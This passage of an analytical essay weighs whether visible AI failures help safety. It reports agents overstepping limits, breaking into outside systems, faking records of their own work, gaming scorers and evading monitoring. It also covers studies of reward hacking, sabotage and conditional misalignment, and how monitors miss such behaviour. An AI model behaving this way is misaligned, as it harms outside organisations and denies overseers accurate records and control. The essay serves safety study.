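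A better AI will probably do more work. If the number of tasks grows by a factor of g, the total number of uncaught errors falls only if d is above 1 − 1%/(gq). The table shows the share of errors people must catch to keep the total from rising.

| New error rate | Same number of tasks | Twice as many | Five times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 67% | 83% | 93% |
| 2% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 1% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
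| 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At an error rate of 2% and five times the work, people would have to catch 90% of errors, more than the 80% they caught when the AI was worse and they had more reason to check for errors. This calculation overstates the problem if people would otherwise have done the extra tasks themselves and made their own mistakes. It applies best when the work is new and its errors affect other people, as when a court receives more AI-written filings than its staff can check.

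The formula also leaves out the harm checkers do when they overrule correct work, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters often did. If checkers overrule a share f of correct outputs, the total share of wrong results is q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f. Suppose they catch 80% of errors but overrule 2% of correct outputs. When the AI errs 5% of the time, checking reduces wrong results from 5% to 2.9%. When it errs 1% of the time, checking raises them from 1% to about 2.2%. Once the AI is reliable enough, less attention gives better results unless the checkers improve too.

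Premise 2 is also that visible failures raise d. How much this helps depends on how long the effect lasts. Suppose an agent fails visibly on 5% of its tasks and makes a silent error on another 3%. Suppose people catch 50% of silent errors while alert after a visible failure and 10% otherwise. These catch rates are close to what Dissanayake and colleagues found immediately after a failure and after one correct task. The 10% is probably too low, which favours premise 2.

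| How long a visible failure keeps people alert | Share of tasks on which they are alert | Silent errors caught | Silent errors missed per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible failures occur | 0% | 10% | 27.0 |
| 1 task | 5% | 12% | 26.4 |
| 10 tasks | 40% | 26% | 22.2 |
| 50 tasks | 92% | 47% | 15.9 |

If a visible failure keeps people alert for one task, repairing all 50 visible failures in every thousand tasks causes them to miss less than one extra silent error. If it keeps them alert for 50 tasks, they miss about 11 more, which could easily matter more than the inconvenience of the visible failures. The experiment with the coding agent points to the short end of that range, but nobody in it did more than six tasks. Someone who loses a week's work to an agent might stay wary for much longer than someone who sees a test fail in a laboratory.

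Premise 2 is therefore true, but the effect is probably weak for the failures that most users see. The premise is best supported when an agent's reliability changes noticeably and its supervisor is skilled and has little else to do. Occasional failures at a steady rate seem to keep people much less attentive, especially if they are busy with other work, and one good result may be enough to undo the effect. Repairing such failures takes some attention, as the weak form of the argument requires. To support the strong form, failures would have to be frequent or memorable enough to keep people alert most of the time, and people would have to keep using the agent anyway.

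## Whether failures give early warning

A visible failure that keeps its user alert for only a few minutes could still do some good if it tells the developer about a more serious problem. Premise 3 is that visible failures expose problems in this way while the stakes are low. That requires four conditions:

1. Someone notices the failure.
2. The failure shares a cause with the danger, so that it is more likely if the danger is real.
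3. People interpret the failure correctly.
4. Someone acts on it, soon enough and for long enough to reduce the danger.

If a failure shares a cause with a danger, and each of the other three conditions independently holds 70% of the time, the failure leads to useful action only about 34% of the time (0.7³).

### How much one failure reveals

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new agent is deeply misaligned. Out of 1,000 such agents, 100 would be misaligned and 900 sound. If 20% of each kind invent a citation in their first week, that makes 20 misaligned agents and 180 sound ones. Misaligned agents are still 10% of that group, so the developer has no reason to change its estimate if its agent invents a citation.

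Now suppose the agent exceeds its authority and conceals it, which 30% of misaligned agents would do but only 3% of sound ones. Then 30 misaligned agents and 27 sound ones would behave this way, so the chance that this agent is misaligned rises to 30/57, or about 53%.

To get the odds that an agent is misaligned after a failure, multiply the odds before it by the ratio of the rate at which misaligned agents fail this way to the rate at which sound agents do. If the odds start at 1 to 9, a 10% chance, and the ratio is 10, they become 10 to 9. The amount of damage doesn't enter the calculation. An agent that wipes a firm's database by mistake may ruin the firm, but if sound agents make that mistake equally often, the estimated chance of misalignment should stay at 10%.

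Nobody knows the real rates, and people who disagree about an actual incident often disagree about how often a sound agent would have done the same. If the developer set up its test so badly that 15% of sound agents would have exceeded their authority and hidden it, 135 sound agents would have done so along with the 30 misaligned ones, and the chance that an agent that did this is misaligned would be only 18%. A developer that blames the test can therefore justify a much milder response, whether or not the test was at fault.

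A second incident would raise the 53% to 92% if it were independent of the first. But two incidents in the same faulty test may provide little more evidence than one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well an agent can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, and it intended each one to work alone, without internet access.

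Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

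OpenAI later traced the behaviour back to May, when agents whose tasks needed files they couldn't reach began leaving notes for one another.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | Who noticed, and what followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Got onto the internet and shared information on a message board | An internal OpenAI team saw both, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
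| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service and scanned the network | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Built a new message board, got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July |
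| 19 July | Gained control of one of OpenAI's own computing clusters | Another alert prompted an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI's staff noticed something wrong at least three times before the attack but did not prevent it. On 27 June, the responders worked out that the agents were using the service as a message board. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response.

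The outage on 4 July was the closest thing to a visible failure, since a shared service stopped working. Staff treated it as a security fault. Their repair happened to wipe the message board but didn't change the agents' tendency to build one, and the agents built another the day after the tests resumed. This is what premise 4 predicts when a repair removes a symptom and leaves the cause. But staff were repairing the service the agents had damaged, while premise 4 is mainly about repairs to the AI itself.

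The incident also gives reason to worry that people may miss the next one. Many agents looked for ways to fake or delete parts of the records of their own work because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained successful fakes, all on a small scale. The scorer didn't check the records, but investigators rely on them to find out what agents have done.

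Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity. They had more than a thousand very long records to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

### Incidents that nobody noticed at the time

Anthropic learned of its own agents' break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one. On 23 July, two days after that disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they had it because someone had misconfigured the tests.

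The earliest of the three dated from April. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The first three incidents involved only six runs, so someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 records at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar doubted that the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

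OpenAI had similar gaps. In June, its agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, but OpenAI did not learn of this until August. The company has been reviewing its agents' past activity since the Hugging Face attack. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

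Most of these failures went unnoticed until people searched old records, so they are poor examples of premise 3, which is about visible failures. They also weren't low-stakes, because the agents had already entered other people's systems.

### How a first interpretation can be wrong

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that lets a model act as an agent.) The models had been told that everything around them was simulated, and their written reasoning generally stated that they believed it.

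In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it correctly reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that the internet was simulated.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew its first interpretation in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and edited the evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model pieces of the original evidence without the rest of the run, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

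The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless about harm. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements about them.

In July, the newest of the three models stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, and Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that more advanced models behaved better. The researchers revised that finding after they reran the episode and the model usually continued the attack.

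Automated monitoring can fail in the same way. Anthropic tested a new monitor that looks for reckless behaviour in a model's written reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

In the example with 1,000 agents, Anthropic first estimated that a sound model would often have done the same in such a confusing test, but later lowered its estimate. A separate case supports the lower estimate. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5 and deliberately left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs.

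In one test, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic replayed the run from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. Three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. If the test alone explained the attack, all four models should have attacked about equally often. However, the comparison starts from one point in one run, and the gap might be smaller elsewhere.

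OpenAI's description of its incident also changed. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the attack a "security incident". By 26 August, it was describing misaligned behaviour that had grown during training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish much more than either company could in its first days, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. That may be too long for a developer to wait before acting, even though acting on its first impression could mean fixing the wrong thing.

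### A common cause in training

Cheating on a small task is a useful warning only if whatever made the agent cheat could also lead it to do something dangerous. Both companies found evidence of such a connection.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a main cause of the attack. While OpenAI was training a model that contributed to the one mainly responsible, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training rewarded them for it. Most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. In an example OpenAI gives from a decade ago, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

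Anthropic tested the connection directly by training a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with the measure of its own success and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, didn't go nearly as far.

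This is the best evidence for premise 3, because it connects a common and fairly harmless failure with a dangerous one. A developer that catches its model cheating on a coding exercise has reason to worry about what the model would do with more power. However, the researchers deliberately chose tasks that a model could cheat on, so the experiment shows that cheating in training can produce dangerous behaviour, but not how often it does.

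Unsolved and impossible tasks were a second cause of the attack on Hugging Face, which complicates the case for reliability work. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of the tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

An agent that gives up on an impossible task fails visibly, so its user learns that something is wrong with the task. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent, which makes that kind of failure rarer, and its agents looked for increasingly risky ways to succeed. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising that a task is broken and for asking for help or stopping safely, which in effect restores the visible failure that the earlier training discouraged.

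Ordinary customers might never have seen the dangerous behaviour. When OpenAI ran a new test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise computer systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. The failures customers see can therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves inside the company, where it may have more freedom and fewer safeguards.

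Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore evidence that agents will do harm to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that AI systems have secret long-term aims. People waiting for proof of secret aims may ignore the warning that agents will do harm to complete a task.

### What the developers stopped

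After the attack, both companies halted some of their work. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading AI developers, after OpenAI, to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training because of rogue agents. Most of the pauses lasted from a few days to several weeks.

| What stopped | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber tests | The outage of 4 July | About two days |
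| Anthropic's cyber tests | Its search for incidents like OpenAI's | From 23 July, with tests running again by 31 August |
| All work with the OpenAI model mainly responsible for the attack | The Hugging Face attack | From 25 July, with no end date given |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The attack, and the abilities of its next model | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | The same | Until 28 August |
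| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning | Its own incidents | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model got limited internet access in September | Until 1 October |

The companies used the time to change how they worked. OpenAI isolated its tests more thoroughly and extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. After a severe alert, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would probably have stopped the test that on-call staff allowed to continue on 27 June.

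Anthropic asked outside testers to check that every task can be solved and to tell the model explicitly what it may attack. The UK AI Security Institute no longer turns on internet access by default in its cyber tests.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case meets the conditions better than the attack on Hugging Face did, because the company noticed the failure in its own tests, took it as a sign of what the model might do after release, and acted before the public could use it.

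### Why people ignore warnings

A failure that causes no harm can make people less careful. In 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments about space missions that had narrowly escaped disaster. Participants rated a manager whose mission had been saved by luck about as favourably as one whose mission had gone well. Participants who learned that earlier missions had survived a hazard were also more willing to risk it themselves.

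A few harmless escapes by an AI agent shouldn't do much to reassure its developer that the problem is under control. Suppose the developer starts out thinking that the chance of serious harm per escape is equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 200. Five escapes would all be harmless 77% of the time at the higher risk and 98% of the time at the lower one. After five harmless escapes, the developer should therefore still put the chance of the higher risk at 44%, down from 50%.

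If a failure repeatedly does no serious harm, people may also stop regarding it as a failure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had seen damage to the seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage easier to accept, although the seals weren't supposed to be damaged at all.

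Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied the idea to AI in 2025. He argued that companies were coming to treat the output of unreliable models as safe to act on because nothing had gone badly wrong yet. Anthropic's account of its training describes a possible example, in which automatic checks flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

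The advice given at OpenAI on 27 June might be another example. The responders had traced the suspicious activity to a test in which agents were supposed to attack software, and an agent attacking the wrong software may not have looked very different from one attacking the right software. But OpenAI hasn't explained the responders' reasoning in any detail, and the responders may instead have lacked the authority or information to stop the test.

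Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that even much more alarming evidence might not be enough to make a company stop using its AI. If a company caught its AI trying to escape, he argued, people would disagree about what the attempt meant, and some would blame it on a quirk of training. The AI would also be extremely valuable, and the company would worry about its competitors. He thought the company might well patch the immediate problem and keep using the AI.

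The events of 2026 partly contradict Shlegeris. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face a "warning shot", quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed its most ambitious training at what it described as significant cost. But that model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, so it lost comparatively little by giving it up. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence against his view, because it delayed a product OpenAI wanted to sell while demand for AI was growing quickly.

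The pauses are also consistent with much of what he expected. The companies stopped, added safeguards and started again, mostly within weeks. Whether that was long enough depends on whether the safeguards work. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

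### Whether the response lasts

In February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations with Sydney, its Bing chatbot, to five turns after the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love for a journalist. Microsoft began relaxing the limit just four days later, raising it to six turns, and continued to relax it over the following months.

Limiting the length of Sydney's conversations may have been reasonable, since Microsoft blamed long conversations for confusing the model and could loosen the limit as its behaviour improved. But Sydney's failures were highly visible, and they led only to a temporary restriction on one product. It is also unclear what they were a warning of, since a rude chatbot isn't necessarily likely to do anything worse.

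A much stronger response can fade too. NASA grounded its shuttles for more than two and a half years after the Challenger disaster. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, to damage from falling foam, a problem NASA had also come to accept because earlier flights had survived it.

The changes of 2026 are too recent to judge in the same way, but some have outlasted the pauses. Anthropic added tests based on the incidents to its pre-release checks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that the published assessment of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, includes a section on whether the model tends to publish harmful software in public registries. A routine test is harder to forget than a temporary pause, but it is designed to catch a repeat of the last failure and could miss a different one.

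OpenAI also seems to have become quicker to act. In June, its staff let a test continue after agents had taken over an internal service. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. If deviance were becoming normal at OpenAI, its second response should have been weaker than its first. But the pause came only two months after a public scandal, and OpenAI's response to an incident after a year without one will show whether the change has lasted.

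Anthropic had acted on a much smaller sign in February, before any of these incidents became public. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff saw the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company took these habits as signs of reward hacking, threw away three days of training, and changed the tasks so that the model wouldn't learn the habits again.

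In April, when new training tasks were arriving faster than it could check them, Anthropic also froze changes to its tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. All four conditions held in both cases. The delays lasted days or weeks, and there was no known harm to outsiders.

Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents, but that gaps in it contributed to the ones that happened. It noticed the early signs because it had been building tools to look for them since discovering, late in the training of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that the model was prone to reward hacking. The notes to an imaginary reviewer were useful as a warning because someone was already looking for them, since they wouldn't have stopped a program from running or made a customer complain.

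## Whether training removes the problem or only its signs

When Anthropic's staff noticed a model writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, they changed the training tasks. If they had instead penalised the model for each note, the notes would probably have stopped, but the model might have gone on exploiting its reward without leaving a trace. Premise 4, that repairs remove visible failures but leave the danger, is most plausible for repairs like that penalty.

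Suppose a firm's AI purchasing agent sometimes adds up invoices wrongly, and sometimes overspends and conceals it. If the developer fixes the arithmetic, the overspending continues, but an auditor can discover it as easily as before. If the developer instead penalises the agent each time an auditor catches it concealing an overspend, the agent may learn to conceal overspending better, which would make the problem harder to discover.

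People who distrust repairs often make both complaints at once, but the two repairs have different consequences. Fixing the arithmetic will at most make the firm less cautious, because it no longer sees wrong totals, while the penalty may leave it without evidence of a problem.

### Rewarding fewer error messages

Engineers usually make things work by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, fixing it and trying again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth says humanity probably survives if AI developers can make AI safe this way, so he looks for reasons the method might fail.

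His simplest example is a software executive who worries about errors in the company's product. The executive pays developers a bonus for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers respond by writing software that fails without reporting an error. At first the dashboard looks better and customers get the same service as before. Later the service gets worse, because nobody sees the new errors to fix them.

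Wentworth argues that RLHF removes the errors that raters notice and favours the kinds that people regularly miss, because only noticed errors lower the rating. Wentworth accepts that RLHF also fixes some problems properly in the short term.

An AI can mislead people without being clever or intending to deceive anyone. In one early experiment, a neural network controlling a robot hand learned to hold it in front of a ball, so that the hand appeared to the human rater to be grasping the ball.

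Raters can avoid training an agent to fake results by catching more fakes or by giving more points for honest admissions of failure. Suppose an agent can't finish a task, and raters give it 2 points out of 10 if it admits this, 8 if it presents a convincing fake, and 0 if they catch the fake. If they catch a share d of the fakes, faking earns 8(1 − d) points on average. This is more than 2 whenever d is below 75%, so even raters who catch 70% of fakes are training the agent to fake. If they gave 5 points for an honest admission, they would need to catch only 37.5%. OpenAI made this kind of change when it decided to reward models for recognising broken tasks.

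Wentworth anticipates the reply that organisations constantly reward people for hiding problems and have not destroyed humanity. He agrees, and says that the public often learns of the problems only after a disaster. In his view, humanity has survived because twentieth-century technology made it hard for any disaster to kill everyone. His argument therefore applies to weak AI as well as strong AI, but the consequences he fears depend on much stronger AI.

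### Does training hide more than it fixes?

A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that he treats the cycle of trying and fixing as something that either works or fails. Training on human ratings (RLHF) fixes some problems and hides others. If the cycle can work to varying degrees, and humanity survives above some threshold, the commenter thought RLHF would probably get developers past that threshold, provided they didn't overuse it.

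Wentworth replied that companies would fix the problems their customers and engineers noticed even without safety researchers, so those who worked on RLHF would rarely change the outcome. He also put the chance that trial and error would fail to align AGI at close to 100%. The commenter thought this confidence was unjustified, and pointed out that Wentworth supported it with a long quotation from Christiano, who thinks the effect is far less important.

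Wentworth's reply is about how safety researchers should spend their time. It doesn't show that training on ratings generally makes things worse, which depends on how many problems a particular round of training fixes and how many it hides. Wentworth is also confident that companies will repair noticeable faults, and if he is right, it is harder to rely on those faults for protection.

In response to the charge that RLHF covers up problems, Christiano argued that researchers can still study models that haven't had the training. He added that they can train a model under a weak supervisor and have a stronger one check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading the people who rate it. This is a good answer for a developer, who can keep a copy of the model from before the training and run both versions on the same tasks, but customers and outside researchers usually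 get only the trained version.

His second answer was that superficial problems don't force people into deep repairs. He thought that without RLHF, developers would try many cruder fixes before they tried to understand the cause. Events in 2026 partly support him. OpenAI's repair after the 4 July outage left its agents' behaviour unchanged, although Anthropic's response to the imaginary reviewer went deeper.

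Christiano's second answer weakens premise 4 but does not refute it. If developers would patch a visible failure badly anyway, preserving it achieves little. But until someone patches it, the failure still shows that something is wrong.

### Patching failures one at a time

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) applies the worry about hidden problems to AI that understands how its developer trains it. She imagines a company that trains a very capable model, Alex, using human ratings and automatic scores on many different tasks. The company is in a hurry and takes only simple safety measures. Because raters sometimes misjudge Alex's work, the model scores higher if it does whatever raters will reward than if it is always honest. Cotra calls this strategy "playing the training game".

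Suppose the staff catch Alex getting round a security measure. They penalise the act, search Alex's records for similar acts and penalise those too, then set up artificial situations that tempt Alex to do the same again. Cotra expects this to work well on ordinary faults, such as prejudiced remarks or deleted code, and to make detectable bad behaviour much rarer.

But the penalties teach Alex only to avoid acts that people could discover and punish. If Alex seized control of the company's computers before anyone understood its plan, nobody would be able to penalise it. Cotra therefore thinks that penalising early warning signs would favour waiting until it could avoid punishment. She considers this likely, but not inevitable, if developers take no more specific precautions.

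The blogger Nicholas Decker takes the opposite view. He compares AI alignment to aviation safety, where engineers fix one cause of crashes at a time, for example by inspecting engines for metal fatigue, without a grand theory of crashes. A 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten applies this method to Decker himself in a thought experiment. Slow-witted demons have enslaved him, beat him whenever he tries to escape, and plan to make a million copies of him that are stronger than the demons. They could infer very little from his good behaviour so far about what the copies would do.

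The comparison with aircraft fails in one respect, because a trained model's behaviour may depend on whether anyone is likely to notice. Metal fatigues the same way whether or not an inspector is looking, so each inspection gives engineers reliable information about the next flight. The post gives the example of a child whose parents punish him for stealing biscuits. He may come to accept the rule, grow anxious about biscuits or learn not to get caught, and his parents will find the tin full in every case.

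The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already been trained to be honest, which suggests that they hadn't learned a general rule. But the post also mentions evidence against its own case, a small body of research which found that bad behaviour learned in one kind of training doesn't immediately spread to other settings. If so, developers may prevent much of the harm by no longer setting impossible tasks, and a patch may do more good than the story about the demons suggests.

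### What a clean record is worth

In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, the developer thought there was a 10% chance that its agent was misaligned, and 30% of misaligned agents but only 3% of sound ones would exceed their authority and conceal it. Suppose the developer looks for such behaviour and finds none. Of the 100 misaligned agents, 70 would have a clean record, as would 873 of the 900 sound ones. The chance that this agent is misaligned therefore falls from 10% to 70/943, or 7.4%.

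Now suppose the developer first trains the agent against concealed overreach, which cuts the rates to 3% for misaligned agents and 1% for sound ones without fixing any misaligned agent. Then 97 misaligned agents and 891 sound ones have clean records, and the chance that an agent with a clean record is misaligned falls only to 97/988, or 9.8%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned agents that overreach and conceal it | 30% | 3% |
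| Sound agents that overreach and conceal it | 3% | 1% |
| Chance of misalignment if the developer finds overreach | 53% | 25% |
| Chance of misalignment if the developer finds none | 7.4% | 9.8% |

The training has made both results less informative, so a clean record hardly reassures the developer and a concealed overreach is less alarming than it used to be. The training has also had a real benefit, since far fewer agents overreach, but the lower rate doesn't prove that fewer agents are misaligned.

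The training may have corrected some of the misaligned agents. Suppose it corrects 90 of the 100 and leaves the other 10 overreaching at the old rate of 30%, while sound agents overreach at 1%. The developer would then find about 13 cases of overreach among 1,000 agents. If the training instead corrected none of them and only reduced their rate of overreach to 3%, the developer would find about 12. The developer can't tell these results apart, although 1% of the agents are misaligned in the first case and 10% in the second.

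Cotra described the same difficulty. If researchers keep training out unwanted behaviour until they stop finding any, optimists will conclude that the method works. But a model that had learned to anticipate the tests would produce the same results, so pessimists needn't change their minds.

### Injury rates at Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had reduced personal injuries at its American refineries and had mistaken the falling injury rate for a sign that its process safety was acceptable. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions.

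Many workplace injuries come from falls, cuts and strains, and a company can prevent those without fixing an overfilled tower or a faulty gauge. BP's injury rate did go down, but a sprained ankle would have been about as likely at a refinery that was close to exploding as at one that wasn't, so BP could infer almost nothing about the risk of an explosion from having fewer sprains.

AI developers could make the same mistake if they took a fall in hallucinations as a sign that their agents were well aligned. However, BP was right to try to prevent injuries, and its efforts didn't hide the hazards in its plant. The hazards remained, and managers were falsely reassured because they relied on the wrong figures.

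*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives an example of a danger that goes unnoticed even though no repair has hidden it. Someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it and shares the plans. The generator works perfectly, but it can easily be turned into a bomb. The AI system would have explained this if anyone had asked. Nothing visibly failed, so leaving other faults in the system wouldn't have helped anyone notice the danger.

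A repair that leaves a danger in place does harm only if it also makes the danger harder to find or removes some caution that was protecting people from it. Most of the relevant experiments test whether training makes problems harder to find.

### Teaching models to look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested much the same prediction as Wentworth's. They used RLHF to train small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then judged each model's output from before and after the training. For the reading questions, 35 people saw the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

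The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, once on judgments of similar answers and once on general preferences between chatbots. They trained the programming model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after |
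|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | A rise of 18.3 points |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy but made their failures harder to notice, as Wentworth had predicted. After training, the programs contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for, were harder to read, and were more likely to pass the judges' tests despite being wrong. The reading model learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence.

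The conditions favoured that result, because the judges had little time, the models were far weaker than today's, and the reward for programming deliberately relied on a weak check. The study shows that when supervision is poor, training can select for errors people miss. Commercial developers also use automatic tests and expert raters, which would reduce the effect by an unknown amount. The study is about wrong answers, which may have nothing to do with a model's aims.

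### Safe in conversation, unsafe at work

Anthropic studied a more serious problem in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025). Its researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where it could cheat. After it learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways it had not been trained to. When the researchers asked it to work on a safety project's code, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

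The researchers then gave the model standard safety training based on human feedback, using the kind of requests people type into a chatbot. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. A developer that tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

Three remedies did better: preventing the model from cheating, using a wider variety of situations in the safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, a technique called inoculation prompting. With inoculation prompting, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, perhaps because it no longer learned to associate cheating with bad conduct in general.

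Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether such remedies leave some of the problem in place. A model trained to write insecure code without warning its user is known to start giving harmful or hateful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers tried to prevent or undo this effect, then asked the standard test questions twice, once as usual and once with a cue from the original training.

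In one experiment, the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions. When they also told it to format its answers as text in a Python program, the rate was 22.3%.

Training GPT-4o on a set of recipes, one in five of which was for fish and contained poison, gave a similar result. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip, a question few safety tests would include.

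The researchers also tried to repair a model that was already misaligned. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 examples of good conversation. Its misaligned answers almost disappeared on the usual test. With the programming format they fell to 0.41%, which is ten times the rate without that format but still very low.

These two results have different implications for premise 4. Mixing good examples with bad ones hid a large problem, while later training removed nearly all of it and hid a small remainder. Later training is closer to how a developer repairs a finished model, so that result is fairly encouraging. But the researchers checked for the remainder using a cue they already knew about, and a developer that doesn't know what went wrong in training wouldn't know which cue to try.

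Inoculation prompting also failed to remove the problem completely. In one test, researchers trained a model on harmless-looking answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it gave his name as its own 31% of the time. With inoculation, seven of the ten trained models did so no more than 1% of the time. When the researchers gave the inoculation instruction again, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". However, a differently worded inoculation worked much better, so the size of the effect may depend heavily on details such as wording.

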